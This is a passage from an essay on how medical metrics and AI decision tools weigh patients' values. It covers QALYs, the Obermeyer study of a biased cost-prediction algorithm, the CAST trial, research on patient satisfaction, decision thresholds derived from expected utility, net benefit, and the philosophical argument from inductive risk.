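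The errors cancel only if the average is right for the patients concerned. Defenders of public weights reply that the public pays for the care and that most people don't yet know which illnesses they will have. But most survey respondents have never lived in the health states they value, and patients often adapt to them. If the public's average for life on A were 0.7 instead of 0.8, the service would credit A with only 504 good months and wrongly prefer a rival programme worth 550.

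Common weights can also be unfair. If a permanent disability has a weight of 0.7, ten more years of life count as seven QALYs for a person with that disability and ten for someone in full health, even if both value their lives equally. Some economists respond with another fixed metric, which counts every added year of life equally and applies the weights only to improvements in quality.

### An algorithm that predicted cost

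When a metric doesn't track the outcome it stands for, defenders generally reply that they would replace it with a better one and apply that to everyone. The best evidence for this reply comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which examined a commercial program that many American health systems used to choose patients for extra care.

The extra care included dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. Places were expensive, so health systems wanted to give them to the patients who would benefit most. Because benefit is hard to estimate directly, they assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and bought software to predict need. By industry estimates, programs of this type covered about 200 million people in the United States each year.

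The algorithm took a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. It used these to predict how much the patient's care would cost the next year. At the hospital in the study, patients at or above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified automatically for the programme. The software prompted doctors to consider enrolling other patients above the 55th percentile.

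Researchers can rarely examine commercial algorithms, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, scores and later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol, than White patients with the same score.

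The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. Among patients who qualified automatically, the share who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm nonetheless predicted costs accurately for both groups. Among patients with a median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, so other obstacles must explain the difference. The researchers point to transport, work and child care, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, accurate cost predictions were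 bound to understate Black patients' needs.

The researchers trained three new programs in the same way on the same kind of data to see how much the choice of target mattered. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third how many chronic conditions would flare up. The researchers then looked at the 3% of patients each program scored highest.

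| Target of prediction | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients, to 26.7%. That figure is more realistic than the simulation's 46.5%, because the simulation swapped patients using illness data that no program could have had in advance. Each program also remained reasonably good at finding patients who would score high on the other two measures.

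Doctors' judgement corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health among them would have produced 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the finding. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company changed only the model's target, to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell by 84% to 7,758.

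This result supports the defenders of a common measure, because the remedy was another fixed metric and didn't require asking patients what they wanted. It also shows that such a measure can fail to treat like cases alike, since the program applied the same formula to everyone but gave equally sick people different scores.

The new target, a count of chronic conditions, also has limits. It gives a mild illness the same weight as a severe one, and the study didn't test whether the sickest patients benefit most from extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that there is no single, precise way to measure health.

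### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat

The algorithm's proxy missed people who needed help, and in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), a treatment that improved the trial's proxy killed people.

After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. Patients with more of these beats are more likely to die suddenly, and in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. Doctors used the extra beats as a surrogate endpoint for death. They reasoned that if these beats led to fatal ones, reducing them should prevent deaths.

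CAST tested this directly. The investigators first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo, so by the surrogate measure the treatment had already worked in everyone being compared. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, against 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports one-year survival of 90% with the drugs and 95% with placebo.

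The investigators stopped both arms early. They then tested a third drug, moricizine, in CAST-II and stopped that trial early too. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial: first CAST ... then CAST-II* reports that they stopped CAST-II because too many patients died of heart problems in their first two weeks on the drug and because the trial had little chance of showing a long-term benefit.

CAST and the Obermeyer study both show a metric that failed to track its intended outcome, rather than patients who wanted a different outcome. The patients in CAST had few or no symptoms from their extra beats, so suppressing them brought little noticeable benefit, and hardly anyone would have accepted a higher risk of death for a more regular heart trace. The trial exposed the mistake by counting deaths in both groups, which is itself a fixed metric.

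So neither study helps a patient who would give up months of life to keep her voice. Critics of fixed metrics weaken their case when they cite these studies as proof that patients' values should shape the ranking. Defenders would also go beyond the evidence if they concluded that a better proxy is all anyone needs.

### Choosing targets for newer systems

Developers of medical AI still often choose what is easy to measure. Khan, Sauve and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, note that only 18% of randomised diabetes trials used an outcome important to patients as their main measure. Strokes, amputations and loss of sight take years to appear, while a program can learn from cholesterol tests straight away.

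Khan and colleagues also criticise how researchers judge finished models. A common score, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how reliably a program gives higher scores to people who have a condition than to people who don't. It summarises performance across all patients but doesn't measure what a correct or mistaken prediction means for any one of them. Such scores also can't reveal that a program predicts the wrong thing. The Society of Actuaries, for example, compared the cost algorithm with nine other widely used programs by how accurately they predicted cost, although cost was the wrong target.

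For systems that suggest treatments, Khan and colleagues recommend adding a measure of survival adjusted for health status, which is close to a QALY. They also want developers to consult patients about which outcomes to optimise before building a model. In *Can health technologies be "care optimizers"?*, Onder and Ilkilic (2026) go further and propose judging decision-support systems by patients' wellbeing in five areas, including decision-making and communication. Both proposals would give developers better targets than accuracy alone. But a target chosen by a panel of patients still applies to patients who would have chosen differently.

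### Whether satisfied patients are healthier

A health system might keep one common measure and still respect patients by asking them all how satisfied they are. American insurers already do this, and some use the answers to set doctors' pay. Defenders of clinical metrics object that satisfaction is a poor guide to health, and their best-known evidence is *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012).

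One study used a national survey of 51,946 American adults. Four questions asked how often doctors had listened carefully, explained things clearly, shown respect and spent enough time with them, and a fifth asked them to rate all their care from 0 to 10. The researchers compared the most satisfied quarter with the least satisfied, adjusting for income, insurance, illness and earlier use of care. In the following year, health care spending was 8.8% higher for the most satisfied, and they were more likely to be admitted to hospital. The researchers also had records of deaths for 36,428 people over an average of 3.9 years, and the most satisfied had a 26% higher risk of dying.

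One explanation is that doctors please patients by agreeing to unnecessary tests and drugs, some of which do harm. Another is that very sick people see more of their doctors and appreciate them more. Fenton and colleagues tested the second explanation by leaving out people in poor health with several chronic diseases, and the extra risk rose to 44%.

In a critical reanalysis of the same survey, *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*, Xu, Buta and colleagues (2014) separated deaths that good medical care might have prevented from those it could not. They found a significant link with satisfaction only for the deaths that care could not have prevented, which may mean that the link reflects something about the patients rather than their treatment. This is suggestive at best, since the lack of a significant result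 for preventable deaths doesn't show that there is no link. A stronger objection is that more than half of the respondents had moved to a different quarter of the satisfaction ranking a year later, so a single survey is a weak basis for explaining deaths several years on.

Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues (2019), a group that included members of the original team, studied 92,952 people in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* and counted only deaths within the two years of the survey. They found no link between satisfaction and death when they adjusted only for age, income and similar characteristics. Once they also adjusted for how people rated their own health, the most satisfied quarter had 57% higher odds of dying. Further adjustment for chronic illness and use of care made almost no difference. However, the link held only for women, which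 harmful overtreatment alone would not readily explain.

The adjustment for self-rated health may be part of the explanation. A cheerful woman may call her health "good" when a gloomier one with the same illness would call it "fair", and she may also rate her doctor more generously. Among people who all say "good", the most satisfied could then be sicker than the rest. *The Relationship between Patient Satisfaction with Service Quality and Survival* reports a different effect in lung cancer. The most satisfied patients appeared to live longer, but the link disappeared after adjustment for self-rated health.

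Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings*, tested the overtreatment explanation more directly. They measured how often the patients of 100,743 primary care professionals received eight low-value services, such as scans for ordinary back pain. They took the ratings from an almost entirely different sample of patients, so that patients who both sought more care and liked doctors more could not create a false link. Average ratings differed by no more than 0.058 points on a ten-point scale between the groups with the least and the most low-value care, except on waiting times. Patients whose doctors' practices gave more low-value care reported longer waits.

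The Incidental Economist cites two studies in which people with back pain were far more satisfied after an MRI scan, even when they had no medical need for it. But a doctor who orders many such scans apparently gains little in overall ratings.

Comparisons of hospitals also conflict. Young and Chen studied 3,000 American hospitals and found that quiet rooms affected satisfaction more than medical quality did, and that survival rates had little effect, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Patients as Consumers in the Market for Medicine* (2020). Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the association between patient satisfaction and hospital quality*, compared patients' ratings with safety grades at 1,390 hospitals. The average overall rating fell steadily from 3.3 out of 5 at hospitals with an A to 1.6 at those with an F, although only seven hospitals had an F.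 Averages like these can't show whether the satisfied patients received the safer care.

Most of the wider literature is favourable. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* cites a review of 55 studies by Doyle and colleagues, which reported a positive association between patients' experience and safety or effectiveness in 77%. *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality* (Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues, 2014) also found that better experiences go with closer adherence to treatment and better clinical outcomes. Nearly all of this evidence is observational, because researchers cannot randomly assign satisfaction to patients.

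On balance, satisfaction is too loosely connected to health to replace clinical measures, but the evidence that pleasing patients raises their risk of death is weak. Neither finding counts for or against patients' values, because the five questions that Fenton and colleagues used ask mainly about manners and communication. A patient can give top marks to a kind doctor who talked her into surgery she would have refused had she known the alternatives, and low marks to a brusque one who gave her the treatment she wanted. Ratings of apps and videos have similar problems.

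### Patient-reported outcome measures

Patient-reported outcome measures are a compromise between a purely clinical metric and each patient's own standard. They are questionnaires in which patients describe their symptoms, abilities and quality of life, without a clinician interpreting the answers. They measure patients' health, whereas satisfaction surveys measure what patients think of their care. *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction* found that, in a national sample of 10,157 American adults, people with better self-reported physical and mental health were also more satisfied with their care.

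One widely used example is the 12-Item Short Form Health Survey. It converts a patient's answers into one score for physical health and another for mental health, each with an average of 50 in the general population. Hospitals can compare these scores and follow them over time, much as they would blood pressure. The scores also cover things that survival leaves out, so a drug that adds two months of life but leaves people too tired to climb stairs will look worse on such a questionnaire than on a survival curve.

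Patients rate their own pain on the EQ-5D, but its designers chose the questions, and when researchers convert the answers into QALYs, they weight them by the public's values. Suppose a pianist and a retired clerk both have moderate pain in their hands and give the same five answers. Their answers get the same weight, although the pianist may have lost the thing she cared about most.

Some questionnaires let patients choose what is measured. In the Schedule for the Evaluation of Individual Quality of Life, people name the five areas of life that matter most to them, rate how each is going and say how much each counts. The pianist could give music the most weight. But if she and the clerk both score 60, her score may reflect music while the clerk's reflects grandchildren, and a health service would have trouble using the scores to decide whose treatment to fund.

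## The view that the machine can predict and the patient can value

Defenders of a common measure want one rule for everyone, while McDougall wants each patient's values to shape the ranking. Medical decision analysis partly meets both demands. It applies the same calculation to every patient, combining the probability of each outcome, taken from trials and medical records, with the patient's own judgement of how good or bad that outcome would be. Yu and colleagues trace the approach to the 1950s, when Ledley and Lusted used probability and value theory to analyse how doctors reason.

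This division of labour seems to suit AI. A program can learn from thousands of mammograms how often a certain kind of shadow turns out to be cancer, but a mammogram contains no information about how much a woman dreads surgery. But the patient's answers help only if someone can measure her utilities reasonably well.

### Deriving the threshold

Many programs that read scans produce a probability of disease. Someone has to choose a decision threshold, the probability above which the clinic acts, for example by calling the patient back for a biopsy. Pauker and Kassirer derived such a threshold from expected utility theory in 1980, and *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the steps of the derivation.

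A patient either has cancer or doesn't, and either has a biopsy or doesn't, so there are four possible results, each with its own utility. Let B be the benefit of acting on a real disease, which is the utility of a cancer found minus the utility of a cancer missed. Let H be the harm of acting on a false alarm, which is the utility of being healthy and left alone minus the utility of being healthy and having a needless biopsy. If the probability of cancer is p, a biopsy brings the benefit B with probability p and the harm H with probability 1 − p. The clinic should therefore act when

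pB > (1 − p)H

Adding pH to both sides gives p(H + B) > H, so the clinic should act when

p > H / (H + B)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to H. If B is nine times H, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, and if they are equal, it is 50%. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. That doctor's threshold is 10%, which means the doctor treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

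The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out B/H from a threshold. If a program recommends a biopsy only when the risk of cancer is above 70%, B/H is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, which means the program treats a false alarm as about 2.3 times as bad as a missed cancer. Its developers may never have believed this. They may have chosen 70% because it sounded like a sensible level of confidence. For comparison, Vickers and colleagues think it would be unreasonable for any patient or doctor to demand a risk above 20% before accepting a prostate biopsy.

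Suppose a program gives two women, Ruth and Maya, the same 30% probability of breast cancer. Ruth has young children and thinks a missed cancer would be nine times as bad as a needless biopsy. Maya once had a serious infection after a biopsy and thinks the two would be equally bad. If the harm of a needless biopsy counts as 1, having a biopsy now is worth 0.3 × 9 − 0.7 × 1 = 2.0 to Ruth and 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4 to Maya.

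| Built-in threshold | Judgement it implies | Result at 30% | Ruth | Maya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | A missed cancer is nine times as bad as a false alarm | Biopsy | Suits her | Worse off by 0.4 |
| 50% | The two are equally bad | No biopsy | Worse off by 2.0 | Suits her |
| 70% | A false alarm is 2.3 times as bad as a missed cancer | No biopsy | Worse off by 2.0 | Suits her |

No single threshold suits both women, because the program would advise a biopsy for both at any threshold below 30% and for neither at any threshold above it. The 70% threshold suits Maya only by luck. If her probability were 60%, she would want the biopsy, but the program would still advise against it.

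The threshold depends on medical facts as well as values. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes a serious side effect in 1% of people who take it. If the two events are equally bad, the drug is worth taking above a 10% risk of heart attack, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. A drug that cut the risk by a fifth would be worth taking above 5%. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a number for how bad the patient considers the side effect relative to the disease. Someone who considers it twice as bad as a heart attack would need a 20% risk before taking the first drug. So a patient can say how she compares the two events, but she needs someone else to tell her how well the drug works before she can set a threshold.

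The derivation makes two further assumptions. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) states the first, that the probabilities are calibrated, so about 30 in every 100 patients with a score of 30% have the disease. The second is that utilities are independent of probabilities. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that this fails when the "disease" is the event that treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot. An analyst who includes the clot in both the probability and the utilities counts it twice. They solve this by treating the patient's tendency to form clots as certain and applying the threshold to the risk of another clot. The heart drug example already works this way.

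### Asking people for utilities

A clinic has to find out how Ruth and Maya each weigh the two errors before it can give them their own thresholds. Researchers have several methods for this, which sometimes produce different results.

According to *Evaluating patient values and preferences for thromboprophylaxis decision making during pregnancy*, the standard gamble is the method closest to expected utility theory, but people find marking a point on a scale much easier and quicker. In an example from *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years*, someone in poor health would accept an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of death, but no worse odds, which gives the poor health a utility of 0.8. But the gamble measures attitudes to risk as well as to illness. Someone with frequent headaches who hates gambling might refuse anything below a 95% chance of full health, and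 so appear to rate her headaches at 0.95. In a time trade-off she might rate them at only 0.7, because she would give up three years in ten to be rid of them.

Hönikl, Kelm and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective inter‐individual analysis of quality‐adjusted life years (QALYs) in brain tumor patients*, used both methods with 78 people awaiting surgery near brain areas that control speech, movement or sensation. In the time trade-off, the median utility for paralysis down one side was 0.5, but the answers ran from 0 to 1. At least one patient would have given up all ten years to avoid the paralysis, and at least one would have given up none. A surgeon deciding how much tumour to remove near the area that controls movement would learn little from the median.

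Patients' answers may also change over time. The median utility for depending on others was 0.2 before surgery and 0.5 three months later, when only 23 patients remained in the study. At six months it was 0.1 among the remaining eight. Some patients may have adapted and then changed their minds, or the median may have shifted because patients dropped out.

A small error in one utility can also change the threshold severalfold. Suppose a woman rates a cancer found early at 0.80, a missed cancer at 0.35, a needless biopsy at 0.95 and being healthy and left alone at 1. B is then 0.45, H is 0.05 and her threshold is 10%. If she had rated the needless biopsy at 0.90, her threshold would be 18%, and at 0.99 it would be about 2%. The threshold is this sensitive because a needless biopsy is a small harm on a scale that runs from death to full health. It may be more reliable to ask how many needless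 biopsies she would accept to find one cancer, which is how the doctor in the prostate example arrived at 10%.

In a discrete choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between options that differ in several ways, and researchers work out from the choices how much each feature matters, without asking for a number. Hall, Spencer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening*, gave 250 women 12 choices between two imaginary screening tests and no screening. The tests differed in the number of deaths, false positives, false negatives and overdiagnosed cancers, meaning cancers that would never have caused harm. In the researchers' statistical model, each death had a weight of −0.14 and each false positive a weight of −0.000681. Dividing the first by the second shows that the women would, on average, accept about 205 extra false positives to avoid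 one death.

That figure describes a group of women who varied a great deal in whether they wanted screening at all, so it isn't a threshold for any particular woman. It also compares false positives with deaths avoided, whereas B is the benefit of finding one cancer, and finding a cancer doesn't always prevent a death.

Some people also don't seem to make trade-offs of this kind. Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, ran a similar experiment with 1,018 British adults. About two-thirds belonged to groups that, according to the model, would probably choose screening even if it prevented no cancers or deaths. Only about a quarter clearly weighed benefits against harms. Perhaps the majority valued something the researchers hadn't listed, such as reassurance, which an analyst could add to the list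 of outcomes. They may also have misunderstood the task, which most participants found difficult, and the survey didn't check whether their answers were consistent. If they did misunderstand it, a threshold calculated from their answers would be meaningless, however precise it was.

Researchers have nevertheless carried out decision analyses for individual patients. *Optimal long-term antithrombotic management of atrial fibrillation* describes a study of 260 people aged 70 to 85 with an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Anticoagulant drugs lower that risk but can cause bleeding. About half of the patients whose analysis favoured an anticoagulant were not receiving one. Some may have had medical reasons for not taking one that the analysis left out, but a gap that large suggests that ordinary prescribing often did not reflect what patients wanted.

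### Six ways to use AI in breast screening

In 2022 the philosophers Jonathan Birch, Kathleen Creel and Anya Plutynski and the engineer Abhinav Jha applied this approach to AI in a commentary in *Nature Medicine*. They argued that developers should not build one decision threshold into diagnostic software, because patients differ in how they regard false positives and false negatives. They compared six ways of organising breast screening.

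| Pathway | Clinic asks about values first | What the AI produces | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | A probability of cancer | Reads the scan and makes a recommendation that fits the patient's values |
| B | Yes | A probability and a recommendation that fits the patient's values | Reads the scan and accepts or overturns the recommendation |
| C | No | A probability of cancer | Reads the scan and makes a recommendation without knowing the patient's values |
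| D | No | A probability and a recommendation based on a fixed threshold | Reads the scan and accepts or overturns the recommendation |
| E | No | A decision based on a fixed threshold | Nothing |
| F | Yes | A decision that fits the patient's values | Nothing |

Birch and his co-authors favour A and B. Under either, Ruth would probably have a biopsy at 30% and Maya would not. Under D with a 70% threshold, the program would advise against a biopsy for both, and Ruth would have to rely on a clinician to overturn the advice without knowing why she might want that. Pathway C shows that a human reader alone doesn't solve the problem, because a clinician who knows nothing about the patient's values has to use some other threshold, probably their own.

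A and B differ in who weighs the probability against the patient's values. In terms of Di Nucci's distinction between advice and decision, the AI in A supplies only evidence, while the AI in B also makes a recommendation. A leaves the weighing to the clinician's judgement, and clinicians may not follow the formula. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, gave 41 people, nearly all practising physicians, written cases of a lung clot and of leukaemia. Fewer chose to treat when the benefit shrank relative to the harm, as the threshold model predicts. But a model that added regret and intuition matched their choices better than expected utility alone, even though the researchers had told them in advance how to apply the threshold. If doctors fear the regret of missing a cancer more than their patients do, A may lead to biopsies that patients like Maya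 don't want. In B, the clinician can at least see what the patient's answers imply before overruling them.

For both pathways, the clinic would learn the patient's values from a questionnaire modelled on the ones financial advisers use to gauge an investor's risk tolerance. One question might be whether she would rather risk complications from surgery on a harmless tumour than risk missing a cancer. Others would cover overdiagnosis, overtreatment and the value of extra years of life at different levels of quality. A patient could override her usual answers for a particular decision, just as a bold investor may sometimes want to be careful.

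Answers of this kind don't contain a ratio of B to H, so someone has to decide whether "strongly agree" means a threshold of 5% or 20%, and that is a value judgement made on the patient's behalf. *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, suggests a threshold of 90% or higher for a patient who is averse to treatment. By the formula, a patient with a 90% threshold considers a false alarm nine times as bad as a missed cancer. Many people who call themselves averse to treatment would surely disagree. A questionnaire could guard against this by showing the patient what her answers imply and asking whether she agrees.

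The four researchers also surveyed patients. *Survey of patient advocacy groups regarding the use of AI* (Birch, Creel and colleagues, 2021) reports answers from members of groups connected with Washington University in St. Louis, Stanford and Johns Hopkins. Most were comfortable with some use of AI, but only if a human also read the scan. Most also worried that a clinician or a program might hide the uncertainty of a result from them, or deal with it without considering their values. Jha summarized their view as "They want humans to be the supervisors" (quoted by Washington University in St. Louis, 2022).

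The university calls the survey small. Members of advocacy groups at three leading American universities probably also know more about cancer care than most patients and have stronger views about taking part in it. But the preference for a human reader also appears in a more recent survey, reported in *Patients Support AI as Radiologist Backup in Screening Mammography*, in which fewer than 5% of respondents were comfortable with AI reading their mammogram alone. The claim about values has less support. The first survey shows that people dislike the idea of a clinic ignoring their preferences, but nobody in it went through pathway A or B, so it can't show whether either would lead to choices that suit patients better.

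Birch and his co-authors concede several difficulties. The wording of a questionnaire can change people's answers, as experiments on framing have shown. Many patients have never heard of overdiagnosis and can't weigh it against a missed cancer until someone explains it. Others have no preferences about such outcomes or would rather not state them. The software therefore still needs a default threshold for these patients, and the developer chooses it, as before. Surveys of the public could help the developer choose, because if a default has to reflect somebody's values, the average values of the patients it will affect are easier to defend than a developer's guess.

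A precise probability can also mislead if the program learned from a small or unrepresentative set of patients. A range would better reflect the uncertainty. Whether the range affects the decision depends on the patient's threshold. If the true probability for Ruth and Maya is between 20% and 40%, it is still above Ruth's threshold of 10% and below Maya's of 50%. A woman with a threshold of 25% would need a better estimate or another test.

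Pathways A and B would also be harder for clinicians than following a fixed threshold, and some may be unwilling to use them. The extra work is a drawback in a screening programme where most scans are normal. But a 0.1% probability of cancer falls below almost any reasonable threshold, so clinicians would need to consult the questionnaire only for the minority of scans where the patient's values could change the decision.

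### Judging a model across many thresholds

Developers need to know whether a program is useful before they can ask its future patients anything. Net benefit lets them find out for many possible thresholds at once. It counts the patients with the disease whom the program correctly flags, then subtracts the false alarms after converting them into the same unit. At a threshold t,

Net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

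where n is the number of patients. The last term comes from the threshold derivation. At 10% it is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, so nine false alarms cancel out one cancer found.

Vickers and colleagues use an invented study of men with a raised blood marker for prostate cancer, of whom 10% have a high-grade tumour. A second test finds 40% of these tumours and correctly clears 90% of the other men. Among 1,000 men, it therefore finds 40 of the 100 high-grade tumours and leads to 90 needless biopsies. The alternatives are to biopsy everyone or no one.

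| Threshold | Second test | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35 | 53 | 0 |
| 10% | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 18 | −125 | 0 |

The figures are net benefit per 1,000 men. At a 10% threshold, the test finds 40 cancers and its 90 false alarms offset ten of them. That leaves a net benefit of 30, the same as finding 30 cancers with no needless biopsies. At a 5% threshold, men worry so much about cancer that they do better going straight to biopsy.

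A decision curve plots these figures across all thresholds. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) explains where the curves cross. A program beats treating no one if the share of flagged patients who have the disease is above the threshold, and it beats treating everyone if the share of unflagged patients who have it is below the threshold. In the prostate example, 40 of the 130 flagged men have cancer (31%), as do 60 of the 870 unflagged men (7%). The test is therefore the best of the three strategies for anyone whose threshold is between about 7% and 31%.

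Researchers agree on a range of thresholds that reasonable people might hold and check whether the program has the highest net benefit across that range. Vickers and colleagues say that if it does, clinics should use it whatever an individual patient prefers. The patient's preference still matters for what happens next, because one man with a 15% risk would choose a biopsy and another with the same risk would wait. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* applies the method to a program that classifies breast cells, over thresholds from 5% to 30%. At the 5% threshold, a missed cancer counts about 19 times as much as an unnecessary referral, and at 30% it counts about 2.3 times as much.

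Decision curves don't show which threshold a patient should use. If a model does best between 30% and 40%, Vickers and colleagues call it a fundamental misunderstanding to conclude that patients should choose a threshold in that range. The method also leaves some of the value judgments to professionals. Researchers choose the range of thresholds to consider, and a patient like Maya, with a threshold of 50%, may fall outside it. Even "preference", the guide's suggested label for the bottom of the chart, refers to how the doctor values the outcomes for a given patient, though a conversation with the patient often influences this.

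Net benefit does detect a fault that can't be seen in the area under the curve, the accuracy score that Khan and colleagues criticised. If a programmer divided every predicted risk by ten, patients would stay in the same order, so the score wouldn't change. But a man with a 40% risk would be told it was 4%, and might refuse a biopsy he needed.

Commercial software can have a similar problem. *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds* compares two ways of setting a cut-off for AI that reads mammograms. In one product, the first method set the cut-off at 0.79, where the program found 72% of cancers and wrongly flagged 16% of healthy women. The second set it at 0.35, which raised these figures to 91% and 52%. The study's accuracy figures imply that only about one woman in twenty had cancer, so fewer than one in eight of those flagged at 0.35 had it. If the scores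 were real probabilities, more than one in three would have had it. A woman whose personal threshold was 35% therefore couldn't use that number in this product until someone had converted its scores into real probabilities.

Some researchers want to use net benefit earlier, while a program is still learning. Vickers, Hollingsworth and colleagues (2025), in *Net benefit as an objective function during development of machine learning algorithms*, suggest that training for net benefit could sometimes produce more useful programs than training for general accuracy. The ordinary formula is awkward to train with because its result changes only when a prediction crosses the threshold, while most training methods work by many small adjustments. Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction*, introduce a smoothed version that changes gradually as predictions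 change. A developer who uses it has to choose a threshold, or a set of them, before training begins. A program that learned to predict well around 10% might then predict less well around 50%, where Maya needs accurate predictions.

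## The view that predictions already contain value judgements

Decision analysis takes the probabilities from a program and the utilities from the patient. This works only if the program's figure of 30% doesn't depend on anyone's view of what is good for Ruth or Maya. Many philosophers of science doubt that anyone can produce a figure free of such views.

Yu and colleagues seem to be on both sides, since they want probabilities and utilities kept apart but find value judgements at every stage of building a model. The two positions are compatible, because asking whether prediction and valuation "can be kept apart" may mean at least four things:

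- Do they differ in concept, so that a person could change her mind about one and not the other?
- Can anyone specify a metric without valuing something?
- Do people who see a prediction or a ranking still weigh the outcomes as they would have done without it?
- Do people's values stay independent of a metric that they live with for years?

The conceptual difference between predictions and value judgements is fairly easy to defend. If Maya's fear of infection faded, she would mind a biopsy less, but the chance that the shadow is cancer would still be 30%. If a second scan raised that chance to 60%, she would have no reason to feel differently about biopsies.

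Some concepts, however, describe and evaluate at the same time. Philosophers call them "thick". *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) gives the example of health, which the World Health Organization defines as complete physical, mental and social well-being. A program that predicts a 70% chance of a "good recovery" therefore mixes a forecast with somebody's standard of what is good. Its developer could instead have it predict whether the patient will walk 100 metres unaided six months after surgery, which observers with opposite values could check in the same way. But choosing to predict walking rather than freedom from pain is still a judgement about what matters.

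### The argument from inductive risk

Defenders of value-free science can accept this. In *Objectivity, value-free science, and inductive risk*, Hoyningen-Huene (2023) explains that their ideal allows scientists to choose topics for moral or political reasons and forbids such reasons only in assessing the evidence. On this view, the 70% estimate is value-free even though the choice to predict walking reflects values.

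Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that values affect the assessment of evidence too. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist must decide whether the evidence is strong enough to accept it. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone checking that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should demand more certainty than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk", and Rudner's reasoning became known as the argument from inductive risk.

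The argument clearly applies to a program that labels scans "cancer" or "no cancer", because its threshold implies a view of how bad each kind of mistake is.

The argument applies less clearly to a program that reports only a probability. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied to Rudner that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A physician wants to give the vaccine to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. The same probability that the batch is safe could be high enough for the monkey and too low for the child, so no single verdict serves both. Applying the stricter standard to both would give the vet the wrong answer. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should tell both of them the probability and let each decide. The case against building one threshold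 into breast screening software has the same form, with Ruth and Maya in place of the physician and the vet.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 30%, and so must have decided that the evidence for that figure was good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he considered the objection one of the most serious against his view, and admitted that such difficulties might be fatal to it.

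In practice, Rudner seems to be right that the decision can't be put off forever. A developer eventually has to release the software, and it has to display something. If the developer tests it on 500 scans instead of 5,000, the figures will be less reliable, and whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to patients when the figures are wrong.

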